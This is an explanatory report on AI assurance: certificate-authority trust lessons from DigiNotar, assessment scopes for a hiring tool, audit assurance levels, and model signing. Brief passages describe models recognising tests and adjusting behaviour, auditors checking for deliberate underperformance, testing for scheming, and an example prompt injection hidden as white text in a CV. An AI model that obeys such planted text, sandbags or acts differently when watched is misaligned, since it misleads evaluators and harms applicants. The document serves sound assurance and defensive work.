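The chain can therefore work even if trust is not transitive in general, as long as each party vouches for what the next step requires. The public authority has to be right that the accreditation body can judge assessors of AI systems. The accreditation body has to be right that this assessor can test for bias in hiring. The assessor has to be right about the tool. If the assessor were accredited only for security work, the chain would break, even though every party in it is trustworthy about something.

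Publishing the test procedure can also reduce the amount of trust a chain requires. In another of Christianson's examples, Bob issues security certificates and relies on Carol to run the tests, but the procedure is public, so Alice can repeat the tests or ask a skilled friend to do so instead of taking Bob's word. Similarly, if an assessor published its procedure for swapping the names on CVs, the employer could run a small sample itself and compare the results with the assessor's.

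### What happened at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, founded in 1998, whose certificates browsers accepted worldwide. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), Fox-IT's investigation report published by the Dutch government, an intruder broke into the edge of DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011. The intruder had reached the part that contained the certificate servers by 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the breach on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and hired a security firm. By the end of the month it believed it had the problem under control.

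It had missed at least one. On 28 August somebody publicly posted a false certificate that covered Google's sites. Attackers had been using it for weeks to get between users and Google. A user who typed in Google's address reached the attackers' server, which presented the certificate, and the browser accepted it because DigiNotar's signature was genuine. The attackers could then read the traffic or collect passwords. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran, but called this a very rough guide to the number of people, since several users can share an address and one user can have several.

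Few of those users had probably heard of DigiNotar, and they had no practical way to avoid depending on it. *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, explains that browsers accepted a certificate for any website from any of about 600 authorities. It made no difference which authority Google itself used. With so many authorities, a small risk at each adds up to a large risk for everyone. If each of the 600 had an independent 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be about 45%.

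The damage was hard to contain because the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and tampered with the records. Those servers also held most of the logs. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, so browser makers had to remove DigiNotar from their lists, which disrupted many honest Dutch websites. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September 2011, according to Laurie's *Certificate Transparency*.

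DigiNotar had passed its audits. ENISA notes that an independent auditor examined it every year against a European standard for certificate authorities. Fox-IT nevertheless found no antivirus protection, weak administrator passwords and insufficient logging. In an earlier audit letter, PricewaterhouseCoopers (2008) warned that later changes to the system could invalidate its conclusions, and made no representation about the suitability of DigiNotar's services "for any customer's intended purpose". The auditor thus declined to vouch for two of the four premises, fit with the use and absence of change, so anyone who relied on the letter had to find support for those elsewhere.

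In *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, a post to Mozilla's public mailing list, Schultze (2011) asked whether the auditors would have to explain themselves. Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, listed three ways DigiNotar might have passed its audit: the criteria had a gap, the company hid something from the auditor, or the auditor did poor work. These correspond to the premises about validity, evidence and the assessor, respectively. Participants could not tell from a short formal statement which premise had failed, and Schultze wondered whether Mozilla should have required more of the audit documents to be public.

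### Making false certificates visible

Browser makers and others responded with Certificate Transparency, a project that keeps public logs of certificates. According to the project, an authority first sends several logs a draft of each certificate, marked so that browsers won't accept it. Each log returns a signed promise to add the entry, usually within 24 hours. The authority puts these promises into the finished certificate, and Chrome and Safari require at least two of them. Monitoring services read the logs and can alert a website's owner to every new certificate for its domain.

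The logs are hard to falsify. The software computes a hash of each entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on until one hash is left, which the log signs. Altering an old entry would change that final hash, so anyone who had kept the earlier one could expose the change. Proving that a certificate is in a log of a million takes only about twenty hashes.

Certificate Transparency's *Our Story* dates the first log to March 2013. In 2018 Chrome and Apple began requiring all new certificates to be logged. The logs showed that the certificate authority WoSign had backdated certificates and that Symantec, a much larger authority, had wrongly issued thousands. Browser makers stopped trusting both.

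A log doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, so someone has to read the log to catch it. *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), by the large network company Cloudflare, is an unusually frank account of how the company missed such certificates. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without its permission. Fina said they were for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. All twelve were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs such a log and sells alerts based on it, but its own alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had too many certificates to review by hand. Outsiders noticed the certificates first, and Cloudflare's staff misrouted the first two reports they received.

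### What could carry over to assessment reports

The public record itself could be used in AI assurance. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard published in June, extends the idea of the log to signed statements about any item in a supply chain, including statements signed by an auditor or reviewer. A service checks that a statement meets its registration rules, adds it to a permanent record and returns a receipt. One stated aim is to stop those who issue authoritative statements from hiding or destroying them once they become inconvenient. The standard's examples concern ordinary software, but nothing in the design would exclude a report on a hiring tool.

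An entry for the tool could list the assessor, version, scope, criteria, date and conclusion. The employer could then check whether the report the vendor supplied was the one the assessor had signed, and whether the assessor had since withdrawn it. An assessor could also register an assessment when the work begins, just as a certificate authority logs a draft before the certificate becomes usable. If a vendor received a bad result and quietly went to another firm, the unfinished entry would remain. Over time, the record would also show which assessors had never failed a client.

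However, a receipt does not show that a report is correct. The standard even allows the statement to be encrypted, so the service that records it may be unable to read it. Certificate logs work well because a website's owner knows which certificates they requested and can recognise an unauthorised one at once. An assessor could likewise spot a fairness report forged in its name. But no one has similar knowledge that would expose a mistaken report, which would look like any other entry.

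Enforcement would also be harder, because browsers reject unlogged certificates automatically, whereas employers or regulators would have to decide to refuse unregistered reports. Someone would also have to read the reports and act on them. One participant in the Mozilla discussion recalled an earlier failure at the certificate authority Comodo that its audit report had described "in black & white" beforehand, but no one had acted on the report.

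### What a second assessor adds

How much a second assessor helps depends on whether the two tend to miss the same faults. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each assessor misses 30% of the tool's faults. If their misses are independent, the two together miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of them.

Now suppose both use the same method, and 20% of faults are invisible to it. Each assessor still misses 30% in all, so the remaining 10 percentage points come from the 80% of faults that the method can detect. That is a miss rate of 0.10 ÷ 0.80 = 12.5% on detectable faults. If those misses are independent, the share that both assessors miss is

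0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125² ≈ 0.21.

The employer has paid for two assessments and reduced the share of missed faults from 30% to 21%, when it may have expected 9%. Even ten assessors using the same method would together miss at least 20%. If the second assessor had instead been a weaker one who missed 40% of faults, but independently of the first, the two together would have missed 12%.

Both assessors of the hiring tool might test it by swapping the names on otherwise identical CVs. Neither would then discover that the tool marks people down for a career break, which could disadvantage women whatever their names. Someone with less experience of testing AI might find this quickly by comparing the scores of past applicants with and without such a break. An employer that can afford two assessments should ask what the second assessor will do differently before asking how distinguished the firm is.

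Two assessors who use different methods may still reach the same wrong answer if they rely on the same evidence, such as doctored records from the integrator. Their independence can also fail when both firms want future business from the same client.

### Is it really a chain?

The assurance company Resaro objects to the picture of a simple chain, writing in *A Field Guide to the AI Assurance Ecosystem* that assurance actors "form a network, not a hierarchy". Laws made at the top need pressure from advocacy groups and users below. Auditors need methods and tools from researchers and open-source projects, and insurers and investors need the auditors' findings. Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* similarly describes actors, tools and information flows that depend on one another, and counts independent researchers among those who can provide assurance.

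This description is accurate. A newspaper, for example, might expose a biased hiring tool that had every certificate. But people in a network still have to decide whom to believe and about what, and Partnership on AI itself urges policymakers to prioritise ways of establishing justified trust in assurers. Resaro's account also contains a warning. If insurers depend on auditors' findings, an employer who hears from both may be getting the same findings twice.

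A party's agreement with an assessor's report adds almost no evidence that the report is right if the party would have reached the same conclusion had the report been wrong.

| Who agrees that the tool is fair | When this adds evidence | When it repeats the report |
|---|---|---|
| An insurer | It has claims data from similar hiring tools | It gives a discount to any tool with a certificate |
| A researcher | The researcher ran a new kind of test | The researcher reviewed the published reports |
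| An advocacy group | It collected accounts from many applicants | It welcomed the news that the tool had passed |
| Another employer | It compared scores with later job performance | It bought the tool because competitors had |

Balayn and colleagues found beliefs that rested on one another in the way the last column describes. One product manager at a customer firm trusted the firm to have checked the model, and believed that the firm trusted the provider to build a trustworthy service. The manager, the firm and the provider all appear confident, but possibly none of them has tested anything.

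The value of having several paths also depends on what happens when they disagree. In 2011, browsers accepted a certificate from any one of about 600 authorities, so each additional authority gave attackers another way in. If the logistics company accepts a certificate from any of twenty assessors, the vendor can choose the least demanding, and adding assessors may make the result worse. Extra assessors protect the company only if it requires several to agree, or if one well-founded objection is enough to make it pause and investigate.

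Applicants' objections are the least likely to be heard. An applicant the tool scored unfairly sees the same rejection as one it scored fairly, and a single complaint gives the employer little reason to suspect the tool. A trade union that gathered two hundred complaints might notice that most came from people with a career break, a pattern that neither of the assessors who tested the tool by swapping names would have found.

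## What a third-party assessment can establish

The integrator could truthfully advertise its hiring tool as "independently assessed" after any of four kinds of assessment, each of which supports a different conclusion. An outsider could test what the developer's model can do, test the finished tool, examine the developer's safety practices, or examine how the integrator manages its AI work.

| What the assessor examined | What a favourable report supports | What it leaves open |
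|---|---|---|
| A model's capabilities | The model did, or failed to do, certain things in these tests | How a product built on the model behaves |
| A product in its setting | This version met the criteria on these test cases | Other versions, jobs and settings |
| A company's safety practices | The company follows its policies in the areas examined | Whether a particular product works |
| A management system | The company has an organised way of finding and handling AI risks | How well any of its AI systems performs |

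It is easier for a test to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. A tester who gets the model to write working attack software has shown that it can, but if the tester fails, a more skilled or patient person might still succeed. Even when a test confirms a useful capability, the model may not use it as intended in a particular product. For example, a model that reads the dates on a CV correctly could still mark down a career break if the integrator has instructed it to reward "career momentum".

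Testing the product comes closer to what the applicant wants to know, but *Closing the AI Trust Gap* distinguishes a system's outputs in controlled conditions from its outcomes, which are its effects on people once it is in use. In hiring, the applicant's score is an output and who gets the job is an outcome. If recruiters read only the top fifty names on the list, a half-point difference in score that no tester would worry about can end someone's application.

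Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should assess each company that builds the most advanced models as a whole. An audit can be right about one part of a company and misleading about the rest, which they call an abstraction error. For example, the public product may be well controlled while staff use an internal version with far broader permissions. Components that are safe alone may be unsafe when combined. A company may also secure its public interface but leave its servers so poorly protected that a thief can copy the model and run it without any safeguards.

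The logistics company would still learn little about its shortlist from an audit of the whole developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on AI. Unfair scoring of job applicants might count as unintended behaviour, but an auditor covering all four is unlikely to spend long on it.

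### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. A company that follows it decides which of its activities the system covers and who is responsible for what. The company assesses the risks and the possible effects on people, chooses measures to address them, audits itself, has senior managers review the results, and corrects what went wrong. A certifier reads the documents, interviews staff and samples the records to determine whether the company does this. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certifiers.

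Suppose the integrator has identified bias against certain names as a risk and decided to test every release for it. The certifier picks three releases and finds a test record for each. One record shows that changing the name altered the score for 4% of applications, and that a manager accepted this and gave reasons. The integrator could well keep its certificate, because the standard does not set a maximum for bias. An employer would be wrong to take the certificate, though accurate, as proof that names don't affect scores.

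The certificate is still useful. A test of one version becomes outdated when that version is replaced, whereas a company with good habits should catch some problems in the next version too. And if Kuch and Kirmes are right that assessors can examine complex models only indirectly, the management system may be one of the best things they can examine.

It is uncertain how much good management improves the systems themselves. Kim and colleagues call it a widely accepted premise that the way people design and govern a system shapes its behaviour, but they acknowledge that proving this would take long studies across several fields. Their framework grades process and outcomes separately because each is an incomplete signal. The certificate may be most useful to the employer as a reason to ask for more evidence. A company with a working management system should have bias test records on file, so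 the employer can ask a certified vendor for them and expect an explanation if it cannot produce any.

### Confirmation, robustness and supplementation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. Its report covers its members' most advanced models, but the three purposes it describes also apply to the hiring tool.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, which an assessor can do in three ways. The first is to repeat a test with the same prompts and scoring, which can expose programming errors or show that a small change of wording alters the result. This requires a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation. The second is to review the method, for example by asking whether a quiz about germs measures the ability to make a biological weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Such a review will not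 catch mistakes made while running the test. The third is to review the whole argument from the evidence to the decision to release. A common flaw in these arguments is treating an absence of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. However, the reviewer works from documents, and the running system may differ from what they describe.

Robustness assessments use a different method from the developer's. METR, a research organisation, has its own tasks for measuring how well models do AI research on their own, and Apollo Research tests models for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals of their own. Other assessors attack a model's safeguards as a criminal might. A new method can find faults that the developer's method would always miss, and the second assessor in the earlier calculation added most by finding faults of this kind. The results of attack tests depend heavily on the attackers'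 skill, and the most dangerous attacks may appear only after release, when many more people are trying to get past the safeguards.

Supplementation means outsiders lend the developer expertise or staff for its own assessment. A biosecurity specialist might help design a test. The Forum says this is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialised assessments or adding capacity. The developer's test probably improves, but no outsider has checked the result. If the integrator hires an occupational psychologist to improve its fairness test and then tells customers that it "worked with independent experts", it has described only supplementation.

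In the Forum's account, developers decide when to call in an assessor and how deeply the assessor looks. The account also allows a developer's own staff to carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original work. Under ISO/IEC's definitions, these internal assessments are first-party, however well the staff do them.

Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws another distinction, between generating facts and analysing evidence. An assessor generates a fact by attacking a safeguard, and analyses evidence by reading the developer's risk report and judging whether its conclusions follow. Buck thinks the two probably need different skills, finds it odd that proposals such as *Frontier AI Auditing* combine them, and doubts that one organisation needs to do both. For the hiring tool, a statistician could run an excellent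 name test but not be especially good at judging whether the integrator's complaints process works.

### What different kinds of access reveal

An assessor with access only to the customer's interface can submit applications, swap the names on them, and see whether the scores change. Such tests can show that a problem exists, but they are weaker evidence that none exists, and they seldom reveal a cause.

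With more technical access, the assessor could compare several versions of the model, read the reasoning it writes before it answers, or see the probabilities it gives to each possible next word. Those probabilities might change with the applicant's name even when the final score, rounded to a whole number, stays the same. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to test versions of the model without safeguards, to see how bad things could get if the safeguards failed.

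Internal documents reveal what the company knew and decided. Incident reports, risk assessments and meeting notes could show, for instance, that a customer had complained in the spring about career breaks and that the integrator delayed the repair. Interviews with staff help where the documents omit something or present the company too favorably. An engineer might mention that the team skips the bias test when a release is late.

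An assessor who has the model's weights (its trained parameters) can examine the calculations inside it or train it further to see what it is capable of. For example, if the integrator removed names from applications before scoring, the assessor could look for signs that the model still infers an applicant's sex from hobbies or former schools. If the integrator only rents the model, it cannot grant this access without the developer's agreement.

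Companies have reason to worry about leaks. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from other industries, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops. They add that the company should not be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare for the next round. OpenMined makes software for this purpose and has tried it with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

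Deep access also makes the published report harder to judge, because the public cannot see what the assessor saw. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", not as an insult, for reports that leave out facts their conclusions rest on. Buck includes METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, which drew on the company's private information. When METR and the UK institute test for dangerous capabilities, they instead withhold their own secrets, presumably things like the test questions. Either practice can be sensible, but a reader who is told only that the private evidence looked fine has to rely almost entirely on the assessor.

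### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, whether or not that conclusion is favorable. An auditor could in principle be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

An AAL-1 audit provides limited assurance about one system and takes a few weeks or months. The auditors can use several versions of the system through an interface and turn off its filters. They also get a few internal documents and written statements from the company, and they interview key staff. They can find dangerous capabilities that show up under standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its paperwork. They take the company's statements largely at face value, so they would miss deliberate concealment. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced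 no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

An AAL-2 (moderate assurance) audit takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. They see samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and they interview staff from several departments. They repeat some of the company's tests, look for signs that the model deliberately underperforms, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This should expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results. The auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

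AAL-3, high assurance, is a multi-year relationship with more than one accredited auditor. The auditors have full access to every model, may examine any decision, and monitor the company continuously. They also account for its computing power, because an undisclosed large training run would leave a gap in the totals. This should reveal most concealment. The remaining assumptions are that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. A very suspicious party, such as a rival government, still would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were highest.

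AAL-4, very high assurance, assumes that the company has plenty of money and is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would make short-notice inspections, use hardware that proves which computations took place, destroy sample chips to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. This approach is modeled on the verification of arms control treaties. An entirely new method of cheating could still get past the inspectors.

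Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they said AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

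Higher levels on the scale involve more access, time and suspicion of the company, but none of these fixes a weak measure. An auditor with full access for three years who tests for bias only by swapping names will still miss the hiring tool's penalty for career breaks. The assessments also cost far more than most makers of recruitment software could pay. The scale is still useful for smaller jobs, because the employer can ask any assessor which of the vendor's statements they checked and which they took on trust.

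### Singapore's pilot and a test of a real hiring tool

The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, began the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* explains that the pilot paired 17 organisations that had generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications had to be live or about to go live, and external testers had to test the whole application, not only the underlying model. Checks on paperwork and procedures did not count. The organisations came from Singapore and eight other places and covered ten industries. Twelve of the applications were for internal users and twelve kept a human involved, though these were not necessarily the same twelve.

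Participants found it difficult to decide what to test. They cared most about accuracy and robustness, the rules that applied to their particular use, and harmful content. They rarely used ready-made benchmarks, except to test for harmful content in applications open to the public. Most testers had to build their own data, and the AI Verify Foundation concluded that no one has the "right" test dataset to hand. They relied mainly on human reviewers and other language models to judge the results. The models are cheaper, but people need to check their judgments.

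One of the 17 applications was a hiring tool. AI Verify Foundation's *Fairly AI x Mind* (2025) describes how the testing firm Fairly AI examined software from Mind Interview, a Taiwanese company, that scores candidates' answers to three interview questions. The pilot counted Mind Interview as the deployer, though it sells the tool to employers and would be the integrator in the logistics company's case. Fairly AI ran four kinds of test:

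- For bias, it created artificial candidates who differed in sex and race but gave identical answers, and compared their scores.
- For privacy, it reviewed the three questions by hand and scanned the tool's summaries and explanations for information about age.
- For quality, it wrote good and bad answers and expected the good ones to score above the mean and the bad ones below it.
- As a second quality check, it had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini score the same answers and measured how far the two systems differed.

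The bias test used an impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable results divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50% of men and 42% of women get a high score, the ratio for women is 0.42 ÷ 0.50 = 0.84, which would pass because the threshold was 0.80. The tool's scores vary from run to run, so Fairly AI also had to work out how many times to repeat the test to get meaningful results.

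The case study is a good example of how to state a scope. It lists the thresholds Fairly AI used to test the tool and says that Fairly AI left out security because the tool is for internal use. But it does not publish the scores, so readers cannot tell how well the tool performed. Some of the measures are also weak. An answer that scores barely above the mean passes the quality test, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini might mean that both systems are right or that they share a bias.

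The pilot as a whole was meant to work out how to test such applications, so it gives no pass rate for the 17. In July 2025, Singapore turned it into a continuing programme, the *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

### The early tests at Carnegie Mellon

Unlike Singapore's testers, who left procedures aside, Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon set out to examine procedures and results together. Their assessor interviews everyone from managers to users, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each aspect of the project from "lagging" to "industry-leading", once for how the team worked and once for what came out. The system as a whole also gets one of four grades, the lowest of which means that the assessor did not get enough access to judge. This stops a company from getting a mild grade by withholding evidence.

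For the early tests, the researchers interviewed four people about the document-labelling tool and seven about the housing tool, for one to two hours each. They found problems that no test of a model would have revealed. The private firm had built its labelling tool partly because managers wanted to be seen doing something with AI, although there was little evidence it would work. A user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people's lives but had no way to find out.

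These results support the modest claim that structured interviews can uncover real problems. The researchers applied the framework themselves and revised it between the two cases. The firm had abandoned the labelling tool by the time they arrived. They interviewed nobody who needed housing. They also collected no data on model performance, so they tried out the half of the framework on process but left the half on outcomes largely untested. They had no comparison group, so they cannot tell whether an experienced consultant would have found the same problems without the framework.

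The six experts consulted mostly thought the framework was sound and usable, though three expected that assessors could make mistakes with it, for instance because their judgements differ. One expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

### SOC 2 and AIUC-1

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a combined offering. They describe it as the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending emails or changing records, as well as producing text.

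In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems, such as a rule that only three employees can open the applicant database. The criteria are under revision (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*), so a buyer should check which edition a report used.

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents that covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Sensiba, an accounting firm that offers AIUC-1 audits, says an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs before testers send the agent thousands of hostile prompts. Auditors at Schellman, another assessment firm, collect the evidence, while AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificate. Testers repeat the tests every quarter.

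The pairing makes sense because a company can protect its database perfectly and still run an agent that anyone can trick. Suppose an applicant hides a line of white text in a CV instructing the tool to give it full marks. A SOC 2 examination could easily miss this weakness, but hostile testing is designed to find such weaknesses. Neither is likely to find the penalty for career breaks, because it involves no attacker and no breached control.

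Some companies already collect several of these assessments. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) reports that Fieldguide, which sells AI agents for audit work, added AIUC-1 to an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 report. The three cover, respectively, the agents' behaviour under attack, the company's management of AI and its controls over information, so their overlap is limited. The phrase "thousands of scenarios" indicates how much testing was done, but a buyer also needs to know how many scenarios the agent failed and how badly.

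Most public information about the scheme comes from firms that sell it, and evidence that certified agents cause less harm would be more useful than their descriptions. Desai (2026), from one of these firms, usefully warns in *Schellman CEO* that customers might mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside an assessment's scope.

### Why a passed test can mislead

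A test may measure the wrong thing, in which case it lacks what specialists call construct validity. The Forum gives the example of hacking competitions, which might measure a model's ability to attack real systems or only its ability to solve puzzles. An integrator might show that the hiring tool gives high scores to the people managers hired in the past. This measures how closely the tool matches past decisions, so if those managers overlooked qualified women, a biased tool will do well on the test.

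Even with a good measure, a test with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 cases and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, about six of the logistics company's two thousand applications would result in failures. The calculation assumes that the 1,000 cases resemble real applications. If the tester invented them, or chose them for being difficult, we can infer little from the limit about actual use.

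Real use differs from tests in ways that are hard to imitate. Artificial CVs tend to be tidy, while real ones contain odd formatting, missing dates and unfamiliar job titles. Recruiters may also study the scores carefully during a trial but accept them without checking in the busiest week of the year. Better test data would not reveal this, so an assessor would have to watch the recruiters work or examine their decisions afterwards.

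Some of the most capable models can recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, so tests may understate the risk from the models that most need checking. According to *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, METR has said that testing a model's capabilities before release is no longer enough on its own. For a tool that scores CVs, test recognition is probably a smaller worry than bad test data, but it is another reason to test with real past applications.

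### Reading a report on the hiring tool

Imagine that the integrator sends the logistics company this one-page report:

- Subject: the hiring tool, version 4.2, default settings, applications in English.
- Dates: 2 to 20 November 2026.
- Access: the customer interface, two staff interviews, and bias test records for two of the last nine releases.
- Name test: 1,000 artificial applications for office jobs, each scored under two names. The score moved by more than two points in 6 cases (0.6%). The limit was 1%.
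- Group test: 400 artificial men and 400 artificial women with realistic career histories. The tool put 120 men (30%) and 104 women (26%) above the default cut-off, an impact ratio of 0.87. The limit was 0.80.
- Not examined: security, the underlying model, other settings, and how employers use the scores.
- Conclusion: the tool met the stated criteria.

The report is honest and fairly clear. These are some conclusions a busy reader might draw from it:

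| Conclusion | Does the scope allow it? |
|---|---|
| In version 4.2, changing the name rarely moved an office applicant's score by more than two points | Yes, for applications like the artificial ones |
| Names have no effect on scores | No. Six scores moved by more than two points, and the test ignored smaller shifts, which could still decide who comes fiftieth |
| The tool treats women fairly | No. It met a threshold, but women still passed less often |
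| The tool does not penalise career breaks | No. The assessor did not test this, and such a penalty might explain the gap in the group test |
| The tool is suitable for choosing warehouse supervisors | No. The name test covered only office jobs, and the group test does not state the job |
| The integrator tests every release for bias | No. The assessor saw records for two releases out of nine |
| The tool is secure | No. The assessor did not examine security |
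| The company's hiring is unbiased | No. Nobody looked at what recruiters do with the scores |

The logistics company could narrow several of these gaps without paying for a much larger assessment. It could give the assessor last year's warehouse applications, with personal details protected, and ask it to repeat both tests at the cut-off the company actually uses. It could also ask for the scores of applicants with and without a career break. No report on the tool can settle the question about the company's own recruiters, but the company already holds the records it would need to look into it.

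## Whether the system in use is the one that was assessed

The one-page report on the hiring tool covers version 4.2 with its default settings, as it was during three weeks in November. By January the integrator may have trained the model further, compressed it to run on cheaper computers, let it search the web, or rewritten the instructions that tell it how to score. The employer would still have the same report on file, and an applicant could not tell that the report described an earlier version of the tool.

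The strictest rule would treat two versions as the same only if every file is identical. A computer can check that easily, but the rule would void the report whenever the integrator corrected a spelling mistake. A more useful rule is that two versions are the same for the purpose of an assessment if no difference between them could change a finding that somebody relies on. The answer then depends on what the assessor examined, so one update can leave a security report intact and make a fairness report worthless. Here are four possible changes to version 4.2:

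- **A new page design.** The integrator changes the page where recruiters read the scores. The scores stay the same, so the name test and the group test still hold. A study of how recruiters use the page would not.
- **A new instruction.** The integrator adds one sentence telling the model to value steady career progression. The model itself is identical, but everyone with a career break may now score lower. The assessor should repeat both tests and add one for career breaks.
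- **A compressed model.** Many of the model's numbers change slightly and most scores barely move. But the name test found 6 large shifts in 1,000 cases, against a limit of 10. Five more would turn a pass into a fail, so the assessor has to run it again.
- **Web search.** The tool can now look applicants up online. The assessor's applicants were invented, so a search would have found nothing about them, whereas real applicants have photographs and social media profiles. Repeating the old tests would not help. The assessor needs new ones.

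The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its effect. Comparing files is still worthwhile, because if everything that affects the scores is identical, nobody has to argue about whether a change matters.

### Fingerprints, signatures and lists of parts

The comparison uses a hash, the same kind of short string that protects website certificates. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. If the assessor recorded the hash of the model it tested, the employer can compute the hash of the model it runs and compare the two. A mismatch doesn't show how much has changed, because altering one number changes the hash as much as replacing the whole model. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) say in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on an ordinary processor takes several minutes. They want to move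 the work to the graphics chips that run the model, partly because each round of fine-tuning or compression requires a new hash and a new signature.

A hash does not show who produced it, so an attacker who replaces a model on a website can also replace the hash printed beside it, but cannot forge the developer's signature on that hash.

An AI bill of materials lists the datasets, software and existing models used to build a system. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba et al., 2025) describes how a working group extended SPDX, an existing standard for software, to cover AI. The group kept 36 of the 103 fields it considered and made few of them compulsory so that people would use the format.

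Many public models come with too little information to complete a bill of materials. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills of materials for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The required fields were always complete, but they mostly identify the model and give the document its structure. Fields on limitations and responsible use often had little or no content. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that training datasets were declared in the site's data fields for only 7.1% of 1.92 million models. Both counts measure only whether information is present, so a completed field could still contain false information.

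Hashes, signatures and lists describe files, but they don't show which program a distant computer ran. Hardware attestation is meant to show that, using a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off area of a processor that even the computer's owner should not be able to alter. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the result with a key that stays inside the chip. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature against the chip maker's key and compare the hash with that of the program they expected.

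### One model file, from developer to employer

Suppose that the integrator downloads an open-weight model instead of renting one, and the employer runs the finished tool on its own computers. The developer uses OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain the format, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, describes the checks along the way. The file would travel like this:

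1. The developer gathers the model's weights, its configuration and its tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments the model reads. Software hashes each file and puts the hashes in a list called a manifest.
2. The developer signs the manifest. It can use its own key, a certificate, or Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an online login and records it in a public log. The signature goes in a separate file, which leaves the model untouched.
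3. The developer uploads everything to a hosting site, which can check the signature too.
4. The integrator downloads the files. Its software checks that it accepts this signer, that the signature is valid, and that every file it will use matches the manifest.
5. The integrator fine-tunes the model. The developer's signature does not fit the new weights, so the integrator signs the result as its own product and should record which model it started from.
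6. The employer repeats the checks from step 4, this time against the integrator's signature, just before loading the model.

The last check has to be strict. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a design in which the model does not start if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature. Otherwise an attacker who controlled the storage could bypass the check by deleting the signature.

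The employer's list of accepted signers works like the browser's built-in list of authorities. Even with a good list, the employer has to trust that nobody tampered with the model before it was first signed. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. Google (2025), which helped launch the signing software, also says the guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

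Some developers already do this. NVIDIA signs each model version with OMS and, according to CoSAI, has done so for every model published in its own catalogue since March 2025.

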